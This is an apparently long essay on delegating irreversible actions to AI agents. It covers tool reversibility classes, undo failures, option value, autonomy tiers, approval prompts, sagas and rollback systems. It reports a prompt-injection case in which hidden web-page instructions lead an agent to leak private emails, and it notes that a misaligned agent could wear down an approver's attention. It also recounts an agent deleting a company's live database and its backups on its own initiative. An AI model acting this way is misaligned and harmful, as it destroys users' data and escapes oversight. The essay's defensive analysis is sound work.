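The baseline mattered as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a human from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they used the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent took a vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Both problems disappeared when they compared each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that step.

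The exact calculation requires working out how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical beyond small grids. The formula also treats all states equally, so losing the chance to move a box counts as much as losing the chance to save a patient. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states and learning the weights from human feedback. People would still have to judge which possibilities matter, as they do when they sort tools by hand.

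### Three requirements for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the tools that agents use into five classes. The examples come from their draft registry.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes no outside state | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Saving a new version of some files in Git, a version-control system |
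| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Running a command that changes database records |

Unlike Zhai and colleagues, they separate actions that nobody can remedy from those that the agent can't remedy alone. This helps a delegator, because a mistake in R3 may still be remediable if the right person is available. For example, if an agent locks an employee out of her account, an administrator can let her back in.

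An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

1. The earlier state is on record in full.
2. The actor already has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every old value meets the first requirement but doesn't help an agent that isn't allowed to restore those values. The third requirement isn't met if an agent puts the wrong price on a shop's website and a customer buys at that price, because restoring the old price, though quick, doesn't undo the sale.

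Preparation can therefore move an action into a more reversible class. An edit to a private file belongs in R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved a copy. The design in *Parallax* (2026) saves such a copy before every destructive action, but it can't guarantee recovery from effects outside the system. Restoring a copy doesn't make people forget what they have read, so Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it.

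Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. A correction is enough if the agent gave the wrong time for a meeting, but it doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis the agent sent to her employer. The same tool can send both emails, so a careful delegator would class the tool by the worse one and make exceptions only for narrowly defined uses. Waghmare and Sufi follow this rule and put any tool they don't recognise in R4. They also warn against exceptions that only look safe. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

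### When undo erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether undo restores what people expect. In the first test, an agent edited a text file and the researchers restored a saved copy. This worked in all four versions of the file if nobody had edited it since. When someone had made a later edit, restoring the copy erased that edit every time. A more careful method compared the saved copy with both sets of changes. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

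In Git, undoing an ordinary saved version worked. If Git was in the middle of merging two lines of work, the same undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent did, the undo removed the colleague's version from the history instead of the agent's, because the command goes back one step from the latest version.

In the database test, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted both. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have passed even though the colleague's row was lost. In another case, where the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left an empty internal table behind.

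Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the page. Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box when the tab was reopened, but Safari did not. None of the three restored an unsaved draft in a rich text editor, one with buttons for bold and italics. If the page had saved every keystroke on the computer, all three recovered the draft.

The researchers picked these cases to probe weak points and used made-up files, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. But they reveal a gap in the three requirements. A colleague who edits the same file is not an outsider, so an action can meet all three and still be unsafe to undo. Waghmare and Sufi separately require any recovery to protect later work. For a delegator, this means a reversible action can stop being reversible once other people build on it.

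### Who decides the class

The draft registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the worst class. Agents seem to use such tools rarely, since Anthropic found that only 0.8% of its sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. The definitions differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a count of tools can be a misleading guide to how often agents use them. Anthropic adds that a single error in these rare actions can still have significant consequences.

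The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry's and 67 were stricter. Most of the disagreement was in the classes between R0 and R4. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 labels in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but with only one of the 31 in R1. The disagreement over R1 is worrying because R1 is the highest class in which Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy lets an agent change something first and tell people afterwards.

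The match rate is weak evidence of how well independent experts would agree, because Sufi is a coauthor of the paper and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI's proposals in batches. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where the judgements are hardest, so the match rate for the whole registry could be higher. Some differences arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether to count the chance that an outsider sees a change.

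Toolmakers also supply their own labels. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026), which defines four labels. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A missing label defaults to the worst case. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry's class for 118 of them. The label-based class was stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. The classes differ partly because no label covers whether compensation is possible. Neither set of classes has been checked thoroughly enough to be treated as correct.

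A tool's maker can also get a label wrong or lie. The Model Context Protocol project warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so it tells developers not to trust labels from unknown servers. It adds that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. Searching a mailbox is harmless by itself, but if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can hide instructions in a page that trick the agent into sending private emails to a stranger.

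Waghmare and Sufi's software deals with this by reclassifying tools as the agent works. Once the agent has read any data, every tool that could send data out moves to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier runs by agents using a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The rule would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that pauses before anything that writes. All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Nobody reran the agents, so we don't know what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

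### Finding the way back before acting

A class says that a way back exists, but the agent may still have to find it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a recovery path before each action and blocks the action if it can't find a good enough one. A human expert first records how each tool's effects could be undone. The program then checks those records against the current state of the database and gives each step of the recovery a score φ between 0 and 1:

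- If another tool exactly undoes the action, φ = w, where w is the expert's confidence in the record.
- If the action can be undone only under some condition, φ = w when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.
- If another tool only compensates for the action, φ = w(1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- If the action uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system, φ = 0.

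A path's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any path that scores below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, for example, a loss of 0.10 gives a score of 0.855, so the action goes ahead, but a loss of 0.20 gives 0.76, so the program blocks it.

A person can read the proposed path and see which step is weak, which a fixed class doesn't allow. For example, in the airline records, rebooking a cancelled flight counts only as compensation because the passenger gets a new reservation number. But the program never tests the path, so if the expert has forgotten that a tool also emails the customer, the program may approve an action that nobody can undo.

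Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the search for a recovery path may not have caused these gains. When the researchers let the program accept only exact inverses, it blocked almost every change, because the airline records contain none. Qwen3-8B, the only model they tested this way, still improved just as much. Kang and colleagues point out that the scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm.

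In the shop, five of the six models did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program most often blocked returns and exchanges there, because it classed them as having effects outside the system. Many of these may have been what the customer wanted. When a customer asks to send back a pair of shoes, the agent should usually do it, even though it can't undo the return.

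## Deciding how much to delegate when some errors are permanent

A shop can sensibly let an agent accept a returned pair of shoes, because the customer wants this and the shop has little to lose. It would be foolish to let the same agent erase customers' order histories without asking anyone. Neither action can be undone, so knowing whether an action is reversible isn't enough to decide whether to delegate it. The delegator also has to weigh the benefit of delegating against the harm a mistake would do, and that comparison has to be made differently when the mistake would be permanent.

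### The value of being able to choose again

Suppose a bus company is considering software that draws up its drivers' rosters. The software would save $10,000 this year. New rules on rest breaks take effect next year. There is a 70% chance that the software will handle them and save another $10,000, and a 30% chance that it won't, in which case fines and cancelled buses will cost the company $40,000. The regulator is testing the software and will announce the result before next year begins.

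The company can adopt the software now and dismiss its schedulers, but then it must keep using the software next year whatever the regulator finds. It can wait for the regulator's findings. Or it can adopt the software now and spend an amount c on a fallback, a tested way of doing the task without the delegated system, such as keeping two schedulers who still know the job.

| Choice | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
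|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate irrevocably | 10 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | 5 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Delegate with a fallback | 10 − c | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 17 − c |

Waiting is worth 7 and delegating irrevocably is worth 5, so the company should wait, even though delegating irrevocably is better than never delegating. Waiting gives up 10 this year but avoids an average loss of 12 next year. The company gets the possible saving next year either way, so the choice depends on how the gain now compares with the bad outcome. If failure cost 20 instead of 40, delegating irrevocably would be worth 11, and the company should not wait.

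The fallback is better than irrevocable delegation if it costs less than 12, and better than waiting if it costs less than 10. Waiting is the better of those two alternatives, so the company should pay no more than 10 for the fallback. This limit doesn't depend on the 70% being right, because the fallback and waiting lead to the same result next year and differ only in this year's saving and the cost of the fallback. But the limit assumes that the fallback always works. If it failed one time in ten when the company needed it, the average loss would be 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.2, and the limit would fall to 8.8.

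Economists use "quasi-option value" to mean the advantage of being able to choose again after learning more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the value of holding off when one can learn, minus the value of holding off when one can't. A bus company that learned nothing would expect to lose 5 by adopting the software next year, so it would never adopt it, and holding off would be worth 0. Holding off is worth 7 when the company can learn, so the quasi-option value is 7 − 0 = 7. A company that had ignored the chance to learn could correct its calculation by subtracting 7 from the value of irrevocable delegation, which changes that value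 from 5 to −2.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, counts only the improvement over the best immediate choice, which is 7 − 5 = 2. The company should wait under either definition. But it should not add either figure to a calculation that already includes waiting as an option, because that would count the same advantage twice.

This argument doesn't assume that the company is averse to risk, because the calculation uses plain averages. It does assume that the company can learn something by waiting, since delay gains nothing if the uncertainty will remain, as the OECD chapter points out. The value of learning also varies. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price they put on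 committing before they knew more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleaner water.

The bus company also faces an all-or-nothing choice. When people can choose how much to delegate, the case for holding back needs further assumptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that this case holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

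### When people can only learn by going ahead

Waiting helps the bus company because the regulator does the testing. But an organisation often can't find out how a system will behave until it uses it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and their example is an oil company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for acting, but how much it does so depends on how large the trial has to be.

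Suppose the bus company can learn whether the software works only by using it, and permanently hands over a share x of its routes this year. This saves the company 10x this year. If the trial goes well, the company adopts the software everywhere next year, which is worth 7 on average. If the trial goes badly, the company is stuck with the software on the routes it handed over, which costs 12x on average. The total is 10x + 7 − 12x, or 7 − 2x. Handing over a tenth of the routes is therefore worth 6.8, and handing over all of them is worth 5. Handing over none is worth 0, because the company never finds out whether the software works. The best choice is the smallest trial that is large enough to show whether it does.

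The company may not learn much about rare mistakes from a small trial. If the software makes a disastrous error in one roster out of 1,000, a trial of 100 rosters has about a 90% chance of containing none. The company would need about 3,000 rosters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So although a clean record in a short trial is good evidence about common mistakes, it is poor evidence about rare ones, which matter most when nobody can undo them.

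David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a larger version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him as saying that people can control a technology early on but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but change is difficult because so much else depends on cars. Change can become difficult for the bus company too, once its payroll and its agreement with the drivers' union rely on the software's rosters.

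Some technologies make this dilemma worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have had more trouble managing the risks of broad, poorly defined capabilities and of technologies whose dangers depend heavily on how people respond to them. An AI agent that can use almost any software fits both descriptions.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, and he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. When a decision is easy to correct, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage, which they can soon repair. According to Genus and Stirling, he also favoured keeping several technical options open and building systems from many small units. A bus company with ten depots could follow this advice by letting each depot switch to the software separately. If one depot's rosters failed, the other nine would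 still run.

Croy objects that ease of correction is expensive and that nobody can judge early on how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. The mistakes that eventually appear may also be too small or rare to justify the expense. Croy therefore asks only that some of the options people develop be easy to correct, and argues that choosing among them requires at least some ability to predict.

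This is a good objection to applying Collingridge's rule in complete ignorance, but delegators are rarely in that position. As Croy says, people in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the car. A company can list what an agent's passwords allow it to do and find out what a backup costs before the agent deletes anything.

### Starting small and making it easy to step back

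In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes a routine for teams that work with AI to expand delegation gradually. The team keeps a register of every task it delegates, with the reason, the degree of autonomy and the system's past performance. It rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that type of task before. An AI that has never done that type of task counts as unproven, however good it is at other things.

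These ratings place a task in one of four tiers. In Tier 1, the AI helps a person who does the work. In Tier 2, it does the work and a person reviews everything before it goes out. In Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if they have no earlier data. In Tier 4, the AI works within set limits, and people handle exceptions and occasionally audit the work. Bara also lets a team keep AI out of a task.

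Bara recommends that a task spend at least three work cycles in Tier 1, five in Tier 2 and eight in Tier 3, with no critical errors, before moving up from each. With two-week cycles, a task would need at least 32 weeks to get from the bottom tier to the top. A task moves down immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or when the team no longer has time for the checks. Any team member can trigger this move without approval.

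The bus company's figures show why this asymmetry makes sense. The company gives up a saving of 10 if it steps back from software that works, but loses 40 if it stays with software that doesn't. People also find it easier to step back if they do it regularly, because nobody has to admit to a disaster. Stepping back only helps if someone can still do the work.

Bara never lets a task with serious consequences go above Tier 2, even after a long and excellent record, which is a sensible way to handle rare errors. But Bara doesn't rate reversibility separately, so a task with moderate consequences can reach Tier 3, where people check only after the work has gone out. They can still correct an internal report at that point, but they can't undo a letter that discloses one client's affairs to another. People have to check an irreversible action before it happens, whatever the system's record. Bara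 has not tested the routine in real organisations and describes the thresholds as estimates.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a similar range based on what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with the agent's help on request |
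| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent down |

The essay argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before each step, so a better model is not by itself a reason to raise the level of autonomy. For keeping delegation remediable, the largest change is between levels 2 and 3, where the user may lose the ability to take over the work directly.

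The essay proposes measuring an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone and then adding human help until its success rate passes a threshold. This measurement would not be enough to decide whether an agent may take irreversible actions. With a threshold of 90%, an agent that succeeded 95% of the time would qualify for level 5, even if it deleted a database every time it failed.

An agent can have more autonomy in some tasks than in others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permission for routine tasks that people can easily reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would receive permission only when needed and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. The agent planning a company dinner, for example, could search for venues at any time, but its permission to pay a deposit might cover one venue, up to a fixed sum, until six o'clock that evening.

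Tomašev and colleagues would also place spending caps and compulsory oversight on agents with little track record, and loosen both as the agents earned trust. They warn that an agent could earn a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A delegator should therefore want evidence from the same kind of task, as Bara does. The response to a failure should also depend on reversibility. If people can reverse the failed task, the system may automatically give it to another agent. If they can't and the task is critical, the system should stop or call a person.

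### What approval prompts cost and catch

Asking a person before an irreversible action is the most obvious safeguard, but each question takes time and the person may give the wrong answer. A prompt is worth its cost when

q × d × L > k

Here q is the chance that the action is a harmful mistake, d is the chance that the person catches it, L is the loss if nobody does, and k is the cost of the interruption. Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause a permanent loss of $20,000. If the person catches half of these mistakes, each prompt prevents $10 of losses on average. If she has stopped reading the prompts properly and catches one in twenty, each prevents only $1. For a reversible action, L is only the cost of undoing it and of any harm in the meantime, so a prompt is often not worth the interruption.

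Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs gives some idea of how many prompts different rules would produce. They counted the prompts in 1,209 harmless runs and, separately, how many of the 29 harmful actions they could identify would have led to a pause.

| When the agent has to ask | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a prompt, out of 770 |
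|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Under a rule that also tracks what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

Asking before every action that writes, instead of only before high-severity actions, adds 808 prompts and catches 9 more harmful actions. Tracking what the agent has read adds 9 prompts and catches 11 more. When to ask can therefore matter more than how often, although this result depends on how the rule treats visits to web pages.

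Even the best of these rules would have interrupted people often, with about 1.6 prompts per harmless run, or one for every four or five actions the agent took. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. The tasks and definitions differ, and Waghmare and Sufi's rule also requires prompts for actions that people could compensate for or reverse with help. Still, the gap suggests that delegators would get far fewer prompts if agents asked only about actions that nobody can undo.

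The harmful actions came from tests in which someone had planted an attack. Attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so people would answer many more prompts about harmless actions for each attack they had a chance to stop. A pause also doesn't prevent harm if the person then approves the harmful action.

Constant approval requests may make such mistakes more likely. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them by habit. They recommend letting low-stakes or predictable work proceed uninterrupted, and requiring more effort from the person, such as a written justification, when the system is uncertain or faces something unexpected. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the same problem for users who act only as approvers. It adds that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit the user's inattention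 and gradually persuade them to approve riskier actions.

Neither work measures how quickly people stop paying attention, but an organisation can measure it in its own staff. Bara suggests inserting known errors into the AI's work and counting how many the reviewers catch, which gives a direct estimate of d. If they catch very few, the reviewers may be there mainly to take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is held liable for an outcome they have no meaningful control over.

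Other safeguards can replace some prompts. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that people approve a budget for compensable actions in advance, so that an agent could cancel a few bookings without asking each time. Saving a copy before a change can also make a prompt unnecessary, but in their replay this only reduced the number of prompts from 1,904 to 1,903, because just 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for it and only one of those was in a harmless run.

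### Publishing a model's weights

A company that trains an AI model can't undo a decision to publish the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. If the company hosts the model on its own computers, it can block a user, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, other people can download, alter and run their own copies. The company can ask them to delete those copies but can't make them, and it can't change the copies itself, so any work to make the model safer has to come before publication. Publishing weights fits Waghmare and Sufi's class of irreversible actions, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders.

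Quasi-option value favours hosting a model first. A company that hosts a model learns how people use and misuse it and can still publish the weights later, whereas it can't take back weights it has published. Outsiders can do things with the weights that they can't do through a company's website, such as retraining the model to remove its safeguards, so hosting doesn't reveal everything. The company can learn about some of this by giving the weights to a few testers under contract, which is a much smaller commitment than giving them to everyone.

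Publishing a model's weights can also make users' dependence on the model more remediable. A hospital that relies on a hosted model may have to stop using it if the supplier withdraws it, changes it or goes bankrupt. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights and computers that can run them, it can carry on, because the publisher cannot take that copy back.

### When keeping a way back costs too much

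Collingridge himself accepted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy argues that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. For small, predictable tasks, the precautions may cost more than the task is worth, and Tomašev and colleagues would let people skip elaborate checks. They worry more that competition will weaken checks on important tasks, since agents that omit them can offer lower prices, and users with little money may have to accept the risk. They therefore propose compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data.

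Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where spending money too early may waste it irreversibly, but delay allows warming that may also be irreversible. A hospital that waits a year to adopt software that detects blood poisoning earlier will know more about the software's errors, but it can't bring back patients whom the software would have saved. In the bus company's calculation, waiting costs only 10 in lost savings. Where waiting leads to deaths, there is a stronger case both for delegating now and for paying for a fallback.

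A fallback can also cause mistakes. If a hospital keeps paper records alongside electronic ones in case the computers fail, a nurse may give a drug based on a paper chart that nobody has updated. The hospital might be safer with a single record and a good backup.

Some commitments are valuable because nobody can reverse them. A bank may fit its safe with a time lock that no employee can open before morning, so that robbers gain nothing by threatening the manager. The bank gives up control for one night at a time, and can replace the lock the next day if it turns out to be a bad idea.

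## Building undo and recovery into the system

For decades, engineers have used several mechanisms to undo a system's mistakes, and all of them have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

### Copies, delays and small steps

A checkpoint is a saved state that people can restore a system to. Suppose a hotel copies its bookings every midnight, and a faulty program scrambles them at five in the afternoon. The hotel can load the midnight copy, but it loses 17 hours of new bookings. Copying every hour would limit the loss to an hour. The hotel also needs to keep older copies, because if the program had been scrambling bookings for three days before anyone noticed, the latest copy would contain errors too.

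Version history records each change separately, along with who made it and when. The hotel can then correct one wrong price without losing the afternoon's bookings, unless later changes depend on that price.

Other mechanisms work by delay. An email program may hold each message for 30 seconds so that the writer can cancel it. Railway hosts other companies' software and databases. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, it collects changes to a customer's system in a list and applies them only after the customer has had a chance to review the list and has approved it. With delayed deletion, the system hides a deleted file and erases it only after a set time, such as 48 hours. Until then, people can restore the file exactly as it was.

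Staged release limits how far a mistake spreads. A company that has to update a million machines can send the update to 1,000 of them first, wait long enough for a fault to appear, and continue only if those 1,000 still work.

### Sagas

These mechanisms work best when one organisation controls the whole system. A trip may involve an airline, a hotel and a car hire firm. None of them will let a travel agent restore the firm's database to an earlier state, so the agent can only ask each one to cancel.

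The standard method for this comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, who were working on a problem within a single database. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, and it may lock the data involved until the transaction finishes. If that takes hours, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets it. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensating transactions make up for the steps already taken. If the saga fails after j successful steps, the full sequence is

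T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Programmers later revived the idea for transactions that span several services, according to *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a glossary entry by the software company Tacnode. Here is such a saga for a trip whose third booking fails.

| Order | Step | Result | Traveller's total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₁: book the flight for $400 | Succeeds | $400 |
| 2 | T₂: book the hotel for $300 | Succeeds | $700 |
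| 3 | T₃: hire a car | Fails, because no cars are left | $700 |
| 4 | C₂: cancel the hotel | Full refund | $400 |
| 5 | C₁: cancel the flight | Refund, less a $50 fee | $50 |

The car needs no compensation because the traveller never hired it. The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may rely on an earlier one. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could leave the traveller with a more expensive hotel booking that she doesn't want.

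The traveller ends up with no bookings, but she has lost $50. Other people may have lost something too, because each booking was real while it lasted. The hotel may have turned away a family while she briefly held its last room. If cars are scarce, the program should therefore try to hire one first. If that fails, it could try another car hire firm before giving up, or ask the traveller whether she would be happy to take the bus.

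A compensation can also fail. If the hotel's computer is down, the program has to keep trying, and the hotel must refund her only once, even if it receives the same cancellation twice. The program also needs a log of the steps it has completed, stored somewhere that survives a crash. Without this log, a program that crashes after booking the flight may restart with no record of a booking to cancel.

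### Carrying sagas over to AI agents

A travel website's programmers can write a compensation for each step because they know the steps in advance. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it may choose one that nobody has written a compensation for.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of AI agents that plan a task together. It adds compensating actions to the agents' steps, tracks the information later steps need, and has separate agents check the results so that no agent approves its own work. The method works only if a compensating action exists and the system can work out the earlier state. For example, it can cancel the hotel booking but can't undo the offense a message has already caused the client.

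STRATUS, a system of agents that run and repair cloud services, uses a safety property called transactional no-regression, which means that an attempted repair should not leave the service worse than before. The system therefore needs a way to roll back failed repairs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, lists this among the useful practices for agents, but notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from software repositories and test systems, with only one study of agent applications in real use.

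### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in their own work. Each time the agent makes a decision, the program saves a checkpoint of the conversation so far and the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes itself a note about what went wrong. The program restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

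In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the images were deliberately faulty test files that the agent had to leave unchanged. But it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent started from scratch 26 times. Each restart restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and no attempt met all the requirements. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, which restored the original files and kept the repairs. It then used the right setting and finished the task.

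Zhuang and colleagues tested the program on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents that could only carry on completed 62.2% of the tasks, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. They then restarted 50 failed runs from the point of failure, with and without the program. Agents rescued 30% of the runs with it and 8% without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

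The researchers also removed one part of the program at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Doesn't restore the files | 43.9% |
| Doesn't restore the conversation | 65.9% |
| Doesn't keep the note | 51.2% |

Agents that restored the conversation but not the files did worse than agents that never rewound. This makes sense, because such an agent remembers a workspace that no longer exists. Agents without the note also did worse than agents that only carried on. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the agents without the note were more likely to repeat their mistakes.

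The tests gave the agents more help than they would usually get. Whenever an agent submitted its work, an automatic checker reported the first requirement the work had not met. An agent writing a market report has no such checker and may never detect that it should go back.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal with this by having a language model review the agent's work at intervals, whether or not the agent asks. If the work has gone wrong, the program returns to the latest checkpoint from before the cause. It also removes memories that the rollback has made false. An agent that found a key in a drawer before the rollback may remember that the drawer had a key in it, but not that it is holding the key. Average success was up to 6.57 percentage points higher than with other methods.

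In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model, Claude, to assess 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Claude judged that restoring an agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in something like the plan or the instructions, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake. AgentRewind's note may help with a bad plan, but it can't correct bad instructions. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, so a checkpoint from shortly before the visible failure would often have contained the fault. The researchers had not yet had people check a sample of Claude's judgements.

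### Effects outside the system

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't recall a message or reverse an order that the agent has placed with another company.

Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any kind of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. Those 27 include works that only correct an agent's memory or compensate for a half-finished task. Even fewer works undo effects in the outside world, such as a payment.

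None of the 27 gives figures for how often recovery succeeds after the agent's stored information is corrupted, how much information the agent loses, or how long recovery takes. Database engineers routinely set targets for all three. The survey covers research, so it may make commercial services look worse than they are, since some have offered delayed deletion for years. Still, a delegator who wants to know whether an agent's undo works will usually have to test it.

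Restoring an agent can even cause new outside effects. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $5,000 invoice and then damages some files. An administrator restores the agent and its files to a checkpoint from before the payment. This repairs the files but doesn't reverse the payment at the bank. The agent's restored memory shows the invoice as unpaid, so it pays the supplier a second time.

The remedy is to log outside actions somewhere that the restoration doesn't reach. Before paying an invoice, the agent records which invoice it is about to pay, and afterwards it records the result. A restored agent has to read the log before it does anything else. If the log shows that a payment began but not whether it went through, the agent checks the payment's status with the bank.

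Ordinary payment software also gives each request a unique number, so that the bank can refuse a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that this is less reliable with AI agents, because a restored agent rewrites its request and may word it differently. A number calculated from the wording would then change too, and the bank wouldn't recognize the duplicate. A number tied to the invoice would be safer, since the invoice stays the same however the agent describes it.

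AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by reading the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating them, so it doesn't resend messages sent during those steps. But an agent that sent an email after the checkpoint may send another when it redoes the work, unless its note mentions the first one.

### PocketOS

On April 25, 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses, posted an account of how a coding agent had deleted his company's live database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the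 company's data, on its own initiative, guessing that the deletion would affect only the test copy.

The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume. Crane wrote that PocketOS had lost three months of reservations. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

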